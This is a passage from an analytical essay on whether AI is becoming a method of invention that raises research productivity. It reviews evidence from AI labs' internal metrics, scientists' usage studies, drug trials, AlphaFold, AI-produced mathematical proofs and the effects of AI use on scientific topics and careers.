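- **Company conference calls.** Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI within ten words of a term such as "research" or "discover".

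The patents are the weakest evidence of the three. They measure research *on* AI, and they levelled off three years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The other two are better evidence that researchers use AI or that companies talk about it, but they do not measure research productivity. The publication counts of 2017 had the same problem. Baily and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive" in the abstract, which fits better than "strong", the word they apply in the conclusion to generative AI's *potential* to be an IMI.

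They acknowledge several risks. Companies may fail to reorganise around the technology, or may build data centres for demand that never comes. Complementary investments can also take decades. Engineers had the basics of solid-state computing by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came some fifty years later. They also question the IMI claim itself, because generative AI may be unable to discover scientific laws if it has only learned rules of thumb, with no model of the structure beneath them. Finally, the gains from older machine learning may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to match them just to keep productivity growth where it is.

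### What Anthropic reports about its own research

AI companies are the obvious place to look for automated research, since they have the best models and the most reason to use them. But the public evidence is limited. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

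In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures of how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese news site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. Claude studied how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. It rated more than 90% of the work as at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none as fully autonomous.

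The 26% figure measures who leads the work, and the judge is a version of the system being assessed. The growth models instead use the share of tasks that machines do without help. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and supervision can become the bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code had already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it.

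Research speed is closer to what the economists want to know. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). There is also disagreement about how much faster staff must work to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what the company had observed. The post's author, from an AI safety research group, guesses that fivefold would be enough.

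This repeats the argument about bottlenecks with different numbers. Suppose researchers and computing have equal weight and the laboratory gets no more chips. To double progress, researchers must work a little over five times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.7, and about forty times as fast if it is 0.51. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to tell these cases apart.

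## What AI has done for science since the paper

Scientists outside the AI companies publish most of their results, so there is more evidence on what AI has done in their fields. Most of that evidence concerns how much individual scientists produce, not research productivity. Even when a field makes more discoveries, the economy may not grow faster for years.

### Spread across the sciences

The prediction that deep learning would spread to many fields has come true. In their 2022 paper, Bianchini and colleagues found 260,459 publications on neural networks from 1990 to 2018. In 2018 such publications were still only 1% of papers in the physical sciences and 0.3% in the life sciences, but both shares were growing by more than 40% a year. Neural-network research in the life sciences also became less tied to computer science. In 1990, about 70% of these papers appeared in journals also classified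 as computer science, but by 2018 only about 20% did.

Bianchini and colleagues called neural networks an "emerging general method of invention". They avoided the 2017 paper's term "general-purpose", partly because such a small share of papers used neural networks and partly because they doubted that AI fits the definition. The first reason has weakened. According to the news site The Slop (2026), Stanford's AI Index counted more than 80,000 natural-science publications that mentioned AI in 2025, up 26% from 2024. They made up between 6% and 9% of papers in every discipline. The two counts are not directly comparable, since a paper can mention AI without using a neural network, but that difference cannot explain such large growth.

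Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) found similar evidence in industry. In *Could machine learning be a general purpose technology?*, they compared emerging technologies using online job postings and concluded that machine learning and related data-science tools were relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology.

Whether AI changes what researchers find is harder to establish. Bianchini and colleagues tested this in the health sciences by comparing neural-network papers with others in the same 100 journals. They counted a paper as novel if its references paired two journals that no earlier paper in the sample had cited together, and if later papers repeated the pairing. Neural-network papers scored 18.6% lower on new pairings within the health sciences, and no differently on pairings across all sciences. They received about 10% more citations on average, but more of them had unusually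 high or low counts. Researchers seemed to be using the networks to study familiar questions in more depth.

A 2025 study for the European Commission by Bianchini and colleagues was more favourable. It found that AI generally raised both novelty and impact across many fields, though some gained little and a few lost. The gains were potentially larger where knowledge was fragmented. Both results may be right, since the health sciences are only one area. But unusual citations are a rough measure of invention, because a paper's reference list can be more or less unusual than its ideas.

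### Cheaper search, slower testing

The 2017 paper also predicted that AI would make search cheaper. The largest study of this so far is by economists at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, compiled an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They cite Cockburn, Henderson and Stern for the IMI idea and expect a true IMI to speed up productivity growth for good. (They also cite Aghion, Jones and Jones for it, although that chapter is about automation.)

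The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Agrawal and colleagues had warned of such a bottleneck in their 2023 model.

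A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, since a laboratory may have more good ideas while testing them as fast as ever. But it makes hours saved a poor measure of scientific discovery. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week would allow about 18% more work, which is a useful gain in individual output but not a revolutionary one. Hall reports that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. The scientists also came from online panels, which probably attract frequent AI users.

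Usage records show which parts of research AI is used for. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) compares some of the usage shares with Anthropic's estimates of how researchers spend their time.

| Research task | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
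|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also asked 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in the life and health sciences, what matters most to their results. They ranked ideas first and data gathering second. Of the tasks in the table, these are the two for which they use Claude least relative to the time involved. The method may explain some of the gap, since a scientist can have an idea during a session that counts as data analysis. But much data gathering is physical. Even if AI reduced the time for every other task to zero, data gathering would limit the average researcher to about 3.5 times the present speed.

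AI could raise research output more in fields with little physical work. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) summarises scenarios from an economic model in Anthropic's report. In these scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI, and rises 15- or 16-fold if AI automates every non-physical stage. Anthropic presents these figures as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

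In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found a different pattern in the use of their company's product. They studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, and reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. They cite Cockburn, Henderson and Stern for the hope that AI can speed up scientific work. Nearly all the scientists they surveyed expected faster discovery in their field. This result measures optimism, since it comes from 250 people answering a hypothetical question about a ten-year timeline, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out.

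All three studies come from companies that sell AI, but their least flattering findings are the most informative. Researchers already analyse data and draft text, so an AI system that only speeds up this work is an ordinary research tool, however many people use it.

### Drugs in trials

Drug discovery was the paper's main example of cheaper search, and drugs found with AI have now been tested in clinical trials. No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Of the earlier candidates, one was dropped by its company in the first phase of trials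 and another failed in the second.

Rentosertib fits the label better. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to develop it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, and recently enrolled the first patient in its final-phase trial (林, 2026, *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？*). Insilico says its methods cut the time between choosing a target and having a preclinical candidate from four and a half years to 17 months, and the cost from $674 million to under $3 million. The cost comparison probably overstates the saving, since industry averages of this kind usually include failed projects. Still, the saving in time is what the 2017 paper predicted.

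Atomwise, the paper's own example, has also done better at finding molecules than at producing medicines. In *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (2024), the company and its academic partners described 318 projects in which its network chose the molecules to test. They found active molecules for every major class of protein. This is good evidence that the method makes the first step cheaper and works beyond a few favourable cases. But nine years after the conference, the company has no approved drug.

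Clinical trials explain most of the delay. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reports that regulators approve only about 12% of the drug candidates tested in people, a rate that has hardly changed in decades. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on these trials. An AI system that doubled the approval rate would roughly halve trial spending per approved drug, while one that designed molecules for free would leave it unchanged. Yet investors have put their money mainly into molecule design, where the technology works best. Some companies are now trying to address the more expensive problem, failure in trials, by simulating trials on virtual patients to spot failures early.

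There is no sign yet that AI has raised research productivity in medicine, measured by approved drugs per dollar. Trials take so long that there could hardly be one. A molecule that a neural network selected in 2023 is very unlikely to be in pharmacies by now.

### Proteins and proofs

The core IMI claim was that researchers would solve previously intractable problems, and DeepMind's AlphaFold fits the paper's account of how. For decades, laboratories worked out protein structures one at a time through slow, expensive experiments and deposited them in a public archive. DeepMind trained a network on these structures, and it could then predict a new protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold's creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold also fits the paper's warning about prediction without understanding, since it predicts a protein's final shape without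 explaining how the protein folds.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, a draft of a chapter published in 2026, took AlphaFold as their main proof of concept. They extend Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's idea under a new name, calling AI a "general purpose meta-technology", a general-purpose technology for discovering other technologies. They write the productivity of science as

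ω = α × β × γ × δ,

where the four terms measure productivity in choosing questions, having ideas, designing what to test, and testing. Doubling any one term doubles the total. That is more optimistic than Codreanu's survey suggests, because extra ideas achieve nothing while they wait in a queue, though better designs can raise the success rate of the tests a laboratory already runs.

Agrawal and colleagues saw the greatest potential in design, where AI can learn from large sets of real or simulated data. They assumed that problems with little data, which depend on judgement, would stay hard for AI for perhaps ten years. That assumption already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics.

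In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also produced with AI.

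These results do not fit the 2017 account of AI as learning from a large data set. The models had trained on existing mathematics, but nobody had thousands of solved cases of the Unique Games Conjecture from which to predict the next one, so the models had to construct an argument. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern based their case for deep learning on prediction. They thought the advances of their time were far from general reasoning, which was fair in 2017, but they underestimated how far the technology could go beyond prediction.

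The paper was also too quick to set symbolic systems aside. The Unique Games proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step by explicit rules. Lean belongs to the symbolic tradition, which the paper had described as stalled. It has turned out to be valuable in combination with neural networks, because it can verify the arguments they generate. The paper's publication counts did not point to this, since they showed no growth in the number of learning papers in mathematics.

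Mathematics probably moved so fast partly because a computer can quickly check a formal proof. In biology, a laboratory has to make a protein and test it in a living system before anyone knows whether a prediction about its function was right. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that automation mostly covers some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Mathematics therefore shows what AI can do for research when testing doesn't slow it down, but in most sciences it does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment "remains short".

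The proofs are discoveries, so they are better evidence for a new method of invention than any number of hours saved. They also weaken the warning about prediction without understanding, since a proof contains the reasons for its result, though people may need a long time to understand it. But the proofs don't show how much computing and expert labour went into each success, or how many attempts failed, so research productivity is hard to measure even here.

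The experience of the physicist Matthew Schwartz suggests that a general reasoning system still has to be adapted to each field, much as Griliches found that breeders had to adapt hybrid corn to each locality. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's site, describes a gap between the famous problems that models solve and what academics get from them in their own work. Schwartz let Claude look for problems that suited it and built a toolkit for exact calculations, which had uses in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The first results were often correct but unremarkable, and they improved once specialists in each field steered the work towards questions they cared about.

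### Narrower topics and smaller teams

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern worried about who would control data and what would happen to expertise. The broadest evidence on AI's side effects comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, and found 310,957 among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

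These ratios are weak evidence of how AI affects a given scientist. Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published a paper that used AI as an AI user, so a scientist with 30 papers has many more chances to qualify than one with three. AI users' advantage persists when they compare scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

They also measured the range of topics covered, by placing papers on a map of science where those with similar content lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of the map than batches of other papers. Researchers whose papers cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other's work, so work gathered around a few popular results without forming a connected field. The main reason appeared to be that researchers used AI more in areas that already had plenty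 of data.

The abstract overstates this by describing it as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they could cover a narrower range of topics without narrowing science as a whole. Any set of papers that share a method would also be expected to show some narrowing, because their abstracts resemble each other. But as AI papers become a larger share of the total, the pull towards subjects with plenty of data could matter more. Scientists in Codreanu's survey also reported a tilt towards safer questions.

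The evidence is mixed on whether companies that gathered data early keep an advantage, as Cockburn, Henderson and Stern expected. AlphaFold learned from a public archive, and most AI models built for science come from universities and governments, according to Stanford HAI, although companies lead in weather and climate models. Drug development seems to fit their prediction better. Tian Zhenglong, of Shanghai Pharmaceuticals' research institute, told 林 that companies still keep their data to themselves, especially data on their failures. He added that firms relying on the same few open models tend to get similar answers, which makes private data more valuable. For general-purpose systems, access to computing may now matter as much as access to data, a possibility the paper hardly discusses.

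The warning about careers has some support. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams on AI papers averaged 1.99 junior scientists (people who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 on other papers. The gap in established scientists was much smaller, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. This is consistent with AI replacing the routine work that juniors do, but computational projects may simply need fewer people than laboratory ones. Juniors who used AI were somewhat more likely to become project leaders, at 45% compared with about 40%, though this difference is statistically weak.

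Newer systems may put more pressure on junior posts. Fengli Xu, one of Hao's co-authors, sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research, and few people raise a hand. When he asks about a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90% do, he told sciencenews.dk (*Using AI gives researchers a career boost*). General AI systems are becoming something like that student, which makes them useful in far more fields than AlphaFold and a closer substitute for trainees. Nobody can yet tell whether this will "break science", a concern raised in the paper, because the harm would appear only later, as a shortage of the experts that trainees would have become.

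### From discoveries to growth

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT posted a paper that seemed for a while to supply the missing measurement of research productivity. It claimed to follow the introduction of an AI tool among materials scientists at a large company, and reported big increases in new materials and patents. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Unlike a study with a biased sample or a poor method, this one can't count even as weak evidence, because its data may not be real. AI may well help materials scientists, but showing that requires other evidence.

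Economists also disagree about whether forecasts of AI's effects should include its effect on research. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Agrawal and colleagues point out that he deliberately excluded changes to the process of science, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within the decade. His estimate therefore doesn't contradict the 2017 paper, which expected most of the growth to come from those changes. The mathematical proofs make his reason for excluding them less convincing, though a theorem doesn't add to GDP until someone finds a use for it.

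Productivity statistics for 2026 cannot confirm or refute the IMI claim. Acemoglu's upper limit is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, too small to distinguish from normal variation in the data. Strong growth could reflect the use of AI in offices, the construction of data centres or the business cycle rather than research. Weak growth would not count against the claim either, since most of the drugs and materials that AI has helped to find are not yet on sale. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might also be offsetting the resulting slowdown, which would leave growth unchanged.

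The statistics can rule out the extreme case that AI-assisted research has already caused explosive growth. Over many years, they could also reveal a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4%, which Agrawal and colleagues would call transformational. Evidence on research productivity, such as the number of drugs approved per dollar of research, should arrive sooner and field by field.
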